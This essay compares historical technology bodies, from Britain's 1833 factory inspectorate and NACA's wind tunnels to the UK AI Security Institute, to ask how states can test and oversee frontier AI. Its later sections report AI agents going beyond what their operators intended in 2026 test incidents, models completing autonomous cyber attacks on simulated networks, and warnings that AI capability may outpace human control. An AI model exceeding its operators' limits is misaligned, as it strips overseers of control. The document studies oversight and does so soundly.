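# What past technology ministries reveal about state capacity to oversee frontier AI

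## Technology ministries, regulators and safety institutes: what they are and how to judge them

Governments have been setting up bodies to oversee new technologies for nearly two centuries. One of the earliest was Britain's factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 with four inspectors to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills. Ministries, laboratories and regulators for aircraft, drugs, nuclear power and computers followed in the twentieth century, and since 2023 several governments have founded institutes to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. All of these bodies face the same difficulty, because the people who understand a new technology best usually work for the firms that sell it, and a government that cannot judge the technology itself has to take those firms at their word.

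### The factory inspectors of 1833

By 1833 Parliament had been passing factory laws for three decades, with little effect. The first, in 1802, told local magistrates to appoint visitors to the mills. Innes explains in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that by 1819, when a House of Lords committee looked into the results, magistrates were appointing fewer visitors, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Parliament passed another Act in 1819, and in 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that it had produced two prosecutions. The Act of 1831 limited everyone under 18 to a 12-hour day but, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, again contained no enforcement procedures.

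The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. Its real novelty was a salaried inspectorate under the Home Office. The inspectors could make regulations and, sitting as magistrates, impose penalties on the spot. They could also investigate. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* reproduces an inspector's 1836 report on Taylor, Ibbotson & Co., whose boys said they had worked from six on Friday morning until four on Saturday afternoon, stopping only for meals and an hour at midnight. The inspector could hardly believe it, so he put the same questions to every boy, got the same answers, and then went to look at the firm's time book in front of one of the masters.

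Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence, cited the inspectorate as a precedent in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan argued that the earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that a government facing a new technology needs expert institutions as well as laws. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan applied the point to AI, saying that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

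The history supports what Narayan said about the earlier laws. But under the Act that followed, four men could not cover some 4,000 mills, and owners still widely evaded the law.

### State capacity and technical capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Britain clearly lacked it in 1802, when Parliament decided to protect apprentices in the mills but had no means of doing so. Technical capacity is the part of state capacity that consists of the staff, equipment and access a government needs to judge a technology without relying on its maker's claims.

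Leonard Horner's career shows why it helps to keep the two apart. Horner, a linen merchant and serious geologist, was a factory inspector from 1833 to 1859, mostly in Lancashire, the centre of the textile trade. The law depended on children's ages, but the evidence of age was poor: a surgeon's opinion or a baptismal certificate of doubtful origin. Martin recounts in *Leonard Horner* that Horner experimented with height and the state of the teeth as objective measures. This gave him a modest technical capacity to check a child's age without trusting the mill or the surgeon.

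Breaches were harder to prove in court. Many of the magistrates who heard the cases were themselves manufacturers. They acquitted on technicalities, set trivial fines and overlooked the intimidation of witnesses whose jobs depended on the accused. Although Horner had the facts, the government still could not carry out its decision.

A modern government can also have the power to fine a company or ban a product without knowing whether a particular AI model is dangerous. To find out, its testers need access to the model, and their legal position can be much weaker than a factory inspector's. The 1833 Act gave inspectors such as Horner the right to enter any working mill. AI testers may have only voluntary access, which a firm grants to its models or data by agreement and may withdraw. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI developers and the US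 government to keep its testers' pre-release access to the most powerful models.

### Capture

A public body can know its subject thoroughly and still be captured, meaning that it regularly serves the industry it oversees in ways that harm the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, expected this to happen to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the commission, because he expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it aged and to shield them from harsher laws.

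The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned this into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which argues that regulators have a life cycle. Public anger at some abuse leads to a new agency, which starts out vigorous. Then the public loses interest and the agency settles into routine. It deals mostly with the firms it regulates, because hardly anyone else is paying attention, and in old age it protects them, even if no one has been bribed.

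The economist George Stigler did not believe in the vigorous youth. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit from the start. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and Stigler listed four ways in which an industry may want to use that power:

- direct subsidies;
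- control over the entry of new rivals;
- measures against substitutes or in favour of complementary products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread);
- price-fixing.

Established firms usually gain more from control of entry than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters lose from these policies, but they cannot vote separately on every airline route or import quota, and the firms concerned have far more at stake in each than voters do.

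Stigler was attacking the view that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair markets. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner calls this the "public interest" theory and its rival the "capture" theory. Stigler's article has become the standard reference for the capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article itself does not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

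Bernstein and Stigler both make capture look close to inevitable, but in Weingast's (1978) model it is not. Politicians in the model look after the wider public for as long as the issue wins or loses them votes. Once it stops doing so, producers dominate the agency, but a captured agency can revive when voters start to care again.

Stigler's method for telling whether a body is captured was to see who gains from a rule and infer its purpose from that. One of his tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two patterns fit an explanation based on competing interest groups. The third fits ordinary concern for the roads equally well, as Stigler more or less acknowledged.

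Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this kind of evidence far too weak. Nearly every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss say, the accuser must give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to meeting this standard, but even there they have doubts about the last requirement.

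They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but they still outweigh its costs. A weakly captured agency therefore needs repair, and abolishing it would leave the public worse off.

Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard will miss some real cases. That seems acceptable for historical bodies, because several other arrangements produce similar results and call for different remedies. A dual mandate is a legal or practical duty on one body both to promote a technology and to keep it safe. A legislature can impose one without industry lobbying. Sponsorship is a department's practice of funding, defending and speaking for an industry inside government. Delegation means letting a regulated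 firm's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.

Friendly relations with industry prove even less. Horner regularly dined with the leading manufacturers of Lancashire and sometimes stayed at their houses, but he still took mill owners to court. The sociologist Peter Evans uses the term "embedded autonomy" for roughly this position, in which an agency is closely connected to industry but keeps its own staff and goals.

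### Five kinds of body

A technology ministry is a government department, headed by a minister, that deals mainly with one technology or with technology in general. It has a budget and a voice in cabinet, and its minister normally has to answer for both the industry's growth and its safety. A state laboratory measures and tests things but can seldom forbid anything. A regulator can forbid things because it has legal powers to license, inspect or penalise. An advisory office studies a technology for ministers or legislators, who make the decisions.

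Safety institutes are the newest kind. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on them, usually without power to block their release, so in practice they combine the work of a laboratory with that of an advisory office. Three AI bodies matter most for the comparison with the past:

- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Narayan puts its technical staff at over a hundred, and it depends on developers' agreement for its access to unreleased models.
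- CAISSI is the US government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and later had the name CAISI.
- The EU AI Office does similar safety work through one of its units, but its main job is to enforce the European Union's AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article from 2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions.

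The table includes historical bodies of all the older kinds. Several changed their names or duties, and the dates cover each body's full existence.

| Body | Country | Dates | Task | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Inspectorate | UK | from 1833 | Enforce the factory laws | Spread to almost all manufacturing; later joined the Ministry of Labour |
| National Physical Laboratory | UK | from 1900 | Measurement standards and testing | Still at work |
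| National Bureau of Standards | US | from 1901 | Measurement standards and testing | Still at work, since 1988 as the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Food and Drug Administration | US | from 1906 | Enforce drug law; since 1938, review new drugs before sale | Still at work |
| Atomic Energy Commission | US | 1946–1975 | Develop nuclear power and regulate its safety | Congress split it in two |
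| Federal Aviation Administration | US | from 1958 | Certify aircraft and oversee air safety | Still at work |
| Ministry of Technology | UK | 1964–1970 | Modernise British industry | A new government merged it into a larger department |
| Department of Electronics | India | 1970–1999 | Build up and control a national computer industry | Became part of a new information technology ministry |
| Office of Technology Assessment | US | 1972–1995 | Advise Congress | Congress ended its funding |
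| Special Secretariat of Informatics | Brazil | 1979 to about 1990 | Reserve the home computer market for Brazilian firms | Lost its role as Brazil opened the market |
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Japan | 2001–2012 | Regulate nuclear safety from within the industry ministry | An independent authority replaced it after the Fukushima accident |

### Four tests

A column of fates says little about quality. Governments have closed competent bodies and kept poor ones for decades. Four questions get closer to what a body was worth while it existed:

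1. Can it check a firm's claim itself?
2. Can it publish an unwelcome finding?
3. Can it get the finding acted on?
4. Can it survive a change of government?

The factory inspectorate did well on the first. Its inspectors questioned workers and read time books, which took persistence more than equipment. Checking an AI model takes specialist staff and a great deal of computing, and the result depends on what the developer lets the testers see. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that access through a firm's ordinary programming interface, where testers send requests and read the replies, may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. It also matters whether testers can examine the model's inner workings, and whether they get the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour.

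The record on publication is mixed. The Home Office frequently required Horner to revise his official reports. In 1856 he refused to revise one which stated that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law on dangerous machinery. But Horner was an unusual official, with a private income and easy social relations with ministers. Martin describes James Stuart, who held the same post with the same powers in Scotland, as lax and possibly corrupt. If only one inspector in four will stand by such a passage, this independence depends more on the man than on the institution, and may be lost with the next appointment.

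Besides their trouble with magistrates, the inspectors campaigned for a long time against "false relays", a shift system that moved children around so that inspectors could not tell how long any of them had worked. Parliament did not end the practice until 1853, twenty years after the first inspectors started work.

The inspectorate, created by a Whig government, survived when the Conservatives took office in 1841. Their Factory Act of 1844 removed the inspectors' powers as magistrates but wrote many of their working methods into law. It helped that the inspectorate had a statutory footing, meaning that its existence and powers were set by an act of the legislature and a minister alone could not end them. The number of sub-inspectors rose from eight in 1833 to 55 in 1878, and by then, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*, the law covered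 almost all of manufacturing. Yet a royal commission of 1876 found the department badly organised. Its two remaining chiefs had been feuding for years and had no superior to settle the dispute. Survival therefore counts in a body's favour only if the body also passes some of the other tests.

Today's bodies have had little time to be tested on the fourth question. AISI is three years old, and the British government has already rearranged the departments around it, in 2026.

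### The limits of historical comparison

No one could calculate odds from these eleven bodies, which come from a handful of countries, mostly the United States and Britain, and from technologies with little in common. Research that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear age has the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and reports methodological concerns raised in some of them: history offers no direct counterfactuals, the argument often rests on a single case, and the surviving record may be biased.

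Selection bias makes this worse. Historians study the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency because of Fukushima, and the Office of Technology Assessment largely because Congress closed it. Even if every regulator with a famous accident also had a duty to promote its industry, that would prove little unless we knew how many regulators had the same duty and no accident, and few people write books about those. Studying long-lived bodies such as the standards laboratories helps a little. So does studying cases in which a government changed one feature of an institution without changing the technology it oversaw, as when Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, though other things were changing then too.

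AI also differs from the older technologies, most obviously in speed. Taking twenty years to close a loophole was slow for cotton mills and would be useless for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months. The other large difference is who leads development. Governments ran the early development of nuclear technology and employed many of its experts, whereas private firms build frontier AI and have most of the skill and computing power. This weakens the comparison with nuclear technology more than the one with 1833, when the mills were also private and the inspectors came from outside.

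Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, because it can teach us why an arrangement that worked for reactors would fail for software. This defence is fair if one looks at mechanisms as well as outcomes. The example of the Lancashire magistrates can show how good evidence comes to have no effect when the people who must act on it have a stake in the industry, but not how often the same will happen to a finding about an AI model.

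## State laboratories that can test a claim for themselves

A factory inspector could check a mill owner's claims by questioning the boys who worked there and reading the time book, but checking an aircraft maker's claim about a wing takes a wind tunnel, accurate instruments and enough experience to recognize misleading readings. Several governments therefore built aeronautical laboratories. The American one operated from 1915 to 1958 and became one of the most respected in the world, though it had no power over manufacturers.

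### Why a government cannot simply buy the judgement

A government with no laboratory can hire consultants or commission a university, but Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about companies, explains why this is a poor substitute. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends on what its people already know about related matters, and they learn much of that by doing research themselves. Research therefore helps an organisation understand other people's results as well as producing its own.

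Governments cannot easily build absorptive capacity in a hurry by hiring, because a new expert is of little use to colleagues who cannot follow the expert's advice. An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may also fall so far behind that it no longer notices what it is missing.

Applying this to a state takes some care, because poor judgement loses a firm money but may not hurt a ministry for years. The mechanism should still be the same. People who run experiments learn which questions are worth asking, build the instruments to answer them, and can repeat a firm's test when they doubt the result.

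### Wind tunnels without a rulebook

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915, in a rider to a naval spending bill, with $5,000 a year and twelve unpaid members. Its laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, opened in 1920. The first wind tunnel there was a copy of one at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and was already out of date.

Like other tunnels of the time, it gave misleading results because the models were small. Air flows around a model as it does around the real aircraft only if a quantity called the Reynolds number is the same for both:

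Reynolds number = air density × speed × length ÷ viscosity

A model at one-twentieth scale, tested at the aircraft's real speed, has one-twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Max Munk, a German engineer on NACA's staff, proposed putting the whole tunnel inside a steel tank and compressing the air to 20 atmospheres. That multiplies the air's density by 20 and hardly changes its viscosity, so the model's Reynolds number matches the aircraft's. Langley had the tunnel running by 1923. Ten years later its engineers published measurements of 78 related wing sections, whose thickness and curvature they had varied step by step. Designers all over the world chose wings from the catalogue.

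A wind tunnel completed at Langley in 1931 was large enough to hold an entire aircraft. In 1938 the Navy sent Langley the prototype of a fighter that was slower than the Navy had hoped. Its manufacturer, Brewster, had no comparable tunnel. Langley's engineers found several small details on the outside of the aircraft that caused drag, and correcting them raised its top speed from about 250 to 281 miles an hour.

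NACA could not have ordered Brewster to change anything. When Congress began to regulate civil aviation in 1926, it gave the job of certifying aircraft to the Commerce Department, as NACA had urged. Manufacturers had little to fear from Langley and benefited from its work. That same year they began attending an annual conference there, where they saw the latest research and proposed problems for the staff to study. They also sat on NACA's technical subcommittees, though most members of the main committee came from government and the universities.

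The historian Alex Roland is less impressed by these arrangements than many of NACA's admirers are. In *Model Research* (1985), a history that NASA published, he treats the conferences partly as political events that left manufacturers ready to argue for the committee's budget. NACA had no rules to bend in the industry's favour, so this is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but the manufacturers and the armed services had a large say in which questions NACA studied.

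### Turning pilots' opinions into numbers

Test pilots of the 1920s could say that an aircraft was heavy on the controls or unpleasant in a turn, but designers could do little with such remarks and buyers could not write them into a contract. American engineers spent about 25 years turning these opinions into specifications, as Walter Vincenti, a former NACA engineer, describes in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

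In flight tests at Langley in 1919, Edward Warner and Frederick Norton measured the position of the elevator (the control surface that raises or lowers the nose) and the force on the pilot's stick at different speeds. The laboratory then developed instruments that could record such readings during a manoeuvre, when a pilot is too busy to write them down.

By 1935 Warner was a member of NACA and was also drafting requirements for a large new airliner, the Douglas DC-4. He asked pilots and engineers what they wanted from it, but had to guess at many of the figures and suggested that NACA work them out. Hartley Soulé, a Langley engineer, tried Warner's draft on a small Stinson cabin plane to see which requirements could be measured. Robert Gilruth then took over the work, simplified the tests and repeated them on more than a dozen aircraft of very different sizes. After each set of flights he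 compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions of the aircraft.

An aircraft left to itself tends to rise and sink in a slow wave that may last half a minute or more. Theorists had studied this motion for decades, and Warner's draft had required it to die away. Langley's tests showed no connection between the motion and pilots' opinions of the aircraft, and pilots corrected it without noticing. Gilruth's report, *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, therefore set no requirement for it. NACA circulated the report in 1941 and published it in 1943.

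Pilots did notice how hard they had to pull in a turn or when coming out of a dive. Gilruth expressed this as pounds of force on the stick for each additional *g*, the unit of acceleration that a pilot feels as extra weight. The figure had to be below 6 pounds in a fighter and below 50 in a transport or heavy bomber. In any aircraft, the pilot also had to need a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure could safely bear, so that he could not tear the wings off by accident.

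The requirement for rolling shows better still what the engineers had learned. A large transport cannot roll as fast as a fighter, and pilots do not expect it to, so no single rate would do for both. Gilruth and his colleagues found that pilots' satisfaction depended on a ratio:

*pb* / 2*V* ≥ 0.07

Here *p* is the roll rate in radians per second, *b* the wingspan and *V* the airspeed. The ratio is roughly the angle of the corkscrew path a wing tip traces through the air. To meet the requirement, a fighter with a 37-foot span at 250 miles an hour needs to roll at about 80 degrees a second, while a transport with a 95-foot span at 150 miles an hour needs only about 19.

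The Army and Navy wrote requirements based on this work into their specifications in 1942 and 1943, and manufacturers then had to meet those requirements to sell aircraft to either service. A single manufacturer would have struggled to do the research, which depended on flying many firms' aircraft with the same instruments and pilots, but a state laboratory could borrow all the aircraft.

### The jet engine

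In 1923 NACA published a study of jet propulsion by Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards. Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as an ordinary engine and propeller. That was a sound reason not to use jets in the aircraft of 1923. By the late 1930s designers were planning aircraft fast enough to change the result, but nobody at NACA had seriously redone the calculation. Frank Whittle ran a jet engine in England in 1937, and a German jet aircraft flew in August 1939.

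NACA did not set up a special committee on jet propulsion until 1941. That same year General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air forces, arranged for General Electric to copy Whittle's engine, and kept the project so secret that most of NACA knew nothing about it. Meanwhile, Langley worked on a less promising design, in which a piston engine drove the compressor, and gave it up in 1943.

Roland blames the way the committee chose its work. The Army, the Navy and the manufacturers brought it problems with aircraft they were already building or planning, and it became very good at improving them. In NACA's defence, engines were largely the business of the manufacturers and the services, its main laboratory specialised in aerodynamics, and no American firm produced a jet before the British did either. But these facts support Roland's point, because a laboratory that takes its questions from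 its clients will probably overlook the same things they do.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts something similar, because expertise builds up in the areas where people already work. Langley's engineers knew as much as anyone about the trouble propellers have near the speed of sound, but they treated it as a propeller problem.

### AISI's tests

Britain's AISI is more like NACA than a regulator. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave two main reasons for founding it: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run some national-security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. The government added that governments needed to understand the technology better before they could make effective policy, which is close to the argument from absorptive capacity.

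The AI Security Institute studies cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, developers' safeguards on their models, AI systems' influence on people's opinions, and whether humans can keep control of a system that does not behave as intended. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. It also tested for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Like Langley, the institute makes its own instruments. It has released Inspect, a toolkit for running such tests, and in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its evaluations.

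Some of AISI's results are ones that developers have little reason to produce. One study compared the cyber skills of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough estimate of how long they have after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before it is available to everyone, with no company able to refuse access.

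AISI also tracks how quickly cyber ability is growing. It measures the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan reported AISI's finding that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above the trend. Woollacott notes in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that an earlier AISI estimate was eight months. At the five-month rate, task length grows to about 5.3 times its starting value in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the eight-month rate.

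AISI runs more realistic tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an AI model can attempt a complete attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

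AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. The builders of the earlier ranges had left a weak path for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy's builders left none and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. AISI published the results on 1 December.

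| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

OpenAI made all three models tested on Zero Energy and had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, under its own definition of that level. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. State laboratories exist to make this kind of check, although in this case AISI confirmed that a product was as dangerous as its maker had said.

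If the twelve runs were independent, twelve successes are compatible with any true success rate above roughly 78%. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public version has. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The jump since April still looks real, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it expects to test other companies' models later, but it needs their consent to do so. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute.

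Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so in every completed run. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range can still show whether one model is faster or cheaper than another, but it can no longer show how far the best models can go. Langley's engineers, by contrast, used Munk's tunnel for well over a decade. An AI laboratory therefore has to keep replacing its instruments just to judge models as well as it already does, and this probably strains its budget more than anything comparable strained NACA's.

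Running such tests also carries risks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had intended. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. Narayan told Parliament that the institute stopped the activity, investigated it and published the findings, and that it is now tightening internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Narayan also said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which reflects poorly on a national testing centre. The episode did give AISI's staff direct experience of a problem they have to advise others on.

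### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's director of research, sent the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

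Their central judgement was that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In *Burnham*, the journalist Josh Self (2026) also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun.

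AISI can defend the letter's cyber figures with its own measurements. It is harder for outsiders to measure what happens inside companies when they use AI to build AI, and on that subject the directors offered expert judgement, which they were right to mark as uncertain. That judgement may still be the most useful part of the letter, since NACA's failure over jets came from not looking beyond its current work.

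Burnham had the letter published the next day and read its main conclusion aloud to the Liaison Committee, the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists what else Burnham announced:

- a cabinet committee on AI, with the prime minister in the chair;
- a plan to seek international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse;
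- an offer of AISI's expertise to other countries, and new international standards for AISI to draft;
- a request to AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute.

It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have helped the attackers. The prime minister had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. The £500 million the Prime Minister's Office mentioned for frontier AI testing and cyber defence was already in the Budget. Even so, the prime minister read out the letter's conclusions within a day of its being written, which is rare for a technical body's work.

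### Whether findings make anyone act

None of Burnham's announcements obliged an AI developer to do anything. The main objection to relying on a laboratory is that it can inform a government very well without changing what anyone does.

NACA's history offers some support for this. In the early 1950s, Langley's tunnel tests indicated that a new Convair interceptor, the F-102, would not meet the Air Force's requirement that it exceed the speed of sound in level flight. Lane Wallace recounts in *The Whitcomb Area Rule* (1998) that Convair's engineers at first doubted the data. They started work with Langley on a better shape, but Convair kept building prototypes to the old design. In early 1954 the prototype failed to exceed the speed of sound, as the tests had indicated. A redesigned aircraft with a narrower waist did so that December.

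Convair did change its mind, because it had a customer who wanted a supersonic aircraft. Manufacturers had a similar commercial reason to act on most of NACA's findings, which showed how to make aircraft faster or easier to fly. A firm that ignored them risked losing sales to a competitor that used them. A finding that a product is dangerous often gives its maker no such reason to act, particularly if the people in danger are not its customers. NACA's influence on industry is therefore a poor guide to how developers will respond to AISI.

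The flying-qualities work answers the objection better. The Army and Navy could always reject an aircraft that flew badly, but until Gilruth's report they could not say precisely what they would reject. A contract that requires less than 6 pounds of stick force per *g* is more useful than one that requires a pleasant aircraft, because both sides can check the number. Good measurement often has to come before an enforceable order, so a government that decides to regulate before it starts building a laboratory will lose years. For AI, the missing measurements mostly concern safety. AISI can measure how well a model attacks a network, but no one has an accepted measure of how reliably people can control a model.

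So far AISI's cyber findings have led to more pressure on the potential victims of AI cyberattacks than on AI developers. On the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to organisations in general. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced before the letter, would impose duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to listen, since an attack would harm them directly.

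By contrast, Burnham is still hoping to agree with other governments on independent checks on developers. The G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. If AISI's five-month doubling continues, AI models will by then be able to complete cyber tasks about five times as long as those they can complete now.

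## Hiring specialists and keeping them

Wind tunnels and cyber ranges are of little use without people who know how to run them, and such people can usually earn more elsewhere. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model to argue that officials make the effort to become experts only if they expect to stay and to have a say in policy.

### When expertise is worth the effort

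Much of what an official has to learn, such as an agency's records system or the fine details of a policy, is of little use in any other job, so an official who learns it and then loses the post has wasted the effort.

The model has two periods and two players, a legislature and an official. Some officials ("zealots") care about what policy achieves, while others ("slackers") care only about pay. In the first period the official decides whether to become an expert, and afterwards whether to stay or take a better-paid job outside government. The legislature decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may depart from the policy the legislature would choose.

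Slackers never become experts, because the effort brings them no extra pay, and they leave at the first opportunity. Zealots may make the effort in return for control over a policy they care about. The legislature gives discretion only where it expects expertise, since officials who know no more than it does would just move policy towards their own views. Zealots need both discretion, because without it they have no reason to stay, and job security, because without it they may lose that discretion before they benefit from their effort.

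A simplified version of the zealot's decision, much cruder than the condition in the paper, is to invest in expertise if

*p* × *d* × *v* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of staying, *d* the official's share of influence over policy, *v* the value the official places on full influence, and *c* the cost of learning. With *v* = 10, *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, the official invests if *p* is 0.8, because the left side is then 4, but not if *p* is 0.5, which lowers it to 2.5. The break-even point is a 60% chance of staying.

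The simplified version leaves out pay, which the full model includes. An expert who stays gives up a higher salary elsewhere. If *g* is the importance of that loss to the official, the condition becomes

*p* × (*d* × *v* − *g*) > *c*

With *g* = 2 and *p* = 0.8, the left side falls from 4 to 2.4, and the official no longer invests. Even a guaranteed job would raise it only to 3, which equals the cost. Job security can therefore make up for a small pay gap but not a large one.

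Both versions also omit the official's successor. In the full model, zealots still care about policy after they leave, so they are more willing to go if their replacement is likely to be equally committed.

Gailmard and Patty set aside skills that are equally useful in other jobs, because the wider labour market already rewards people for learning them. This exclusion matters for AI because a tester's knowledge of machine learning is worth more to an AI company than to a ministry. Knowing how to design a test around secret intelligence, or how to explain the result to a minister, is worth most inside government. Using a later model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude that agencies need quite different rules on pay and promotion depending on whether their staff's expertise has value in the private sector.

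Relying on experts also creates political problems for governments. In Gailmard and Patty's model, only people with strong views on policy become experts. A legislature that disagrees with them too much will prefer to give them no discretion, even though this removes their reason to develop expertise. A government that hires people who worry about AI should expect them to remain worried even after its own view changes.

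### Britain's all-rounders

In 1966 the British government asked a committee under Lord Fulton to examine the home civil service. The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968) described an institution that still relied on the "all-rounder", a gifted layman who could supposedly take a practical view of any problem. Officials could expect a job for life, but the important ones rarely stayed in a post for more than two or three years, and their next post was often in a very different area of government. Expertise depends more on being able to stay with a subject than on job security. Japan's industry ministry also moved its officials around, including those who regulated nuclear safety.

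British scientists and engineers stayed with their subjects but had little influence. They often worked in separate hierarchies, while generalist administrators controlled policy and money. A member of the consultancy group that had studied the service for Fulton later recalled in the New Statesman that this principle was cynically called "the expert on tap, but not on top". In the simplified inequality, a specialist with complete job security (*p* = 1) but only a fifth of the influence (*d* = 0.2) gets a return of 2 for an effort of 3. The committee found that many specialists could practise only their own specialism and knew little about management, as one would expect when they had seldom had a chance to manage.

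According to the report's second chapter, *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service*, the whole service employed 309 accountants, 64 of them on temporary terms. The service excluded accountants from financial control, and only six of their posts paid more than £3,650 a year. The number of economists had risen from 19 in 1963 to 106 in 1967, which the committee still considered slow. It concluded that generalists often had to advise on subjects they did not understand well enough.

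The committee proposed that administrators specialise, at least early in their careers, in either economic and financial work or social policy. It wanted specialists to have more responsibility and training in management, but not to replace administrators.

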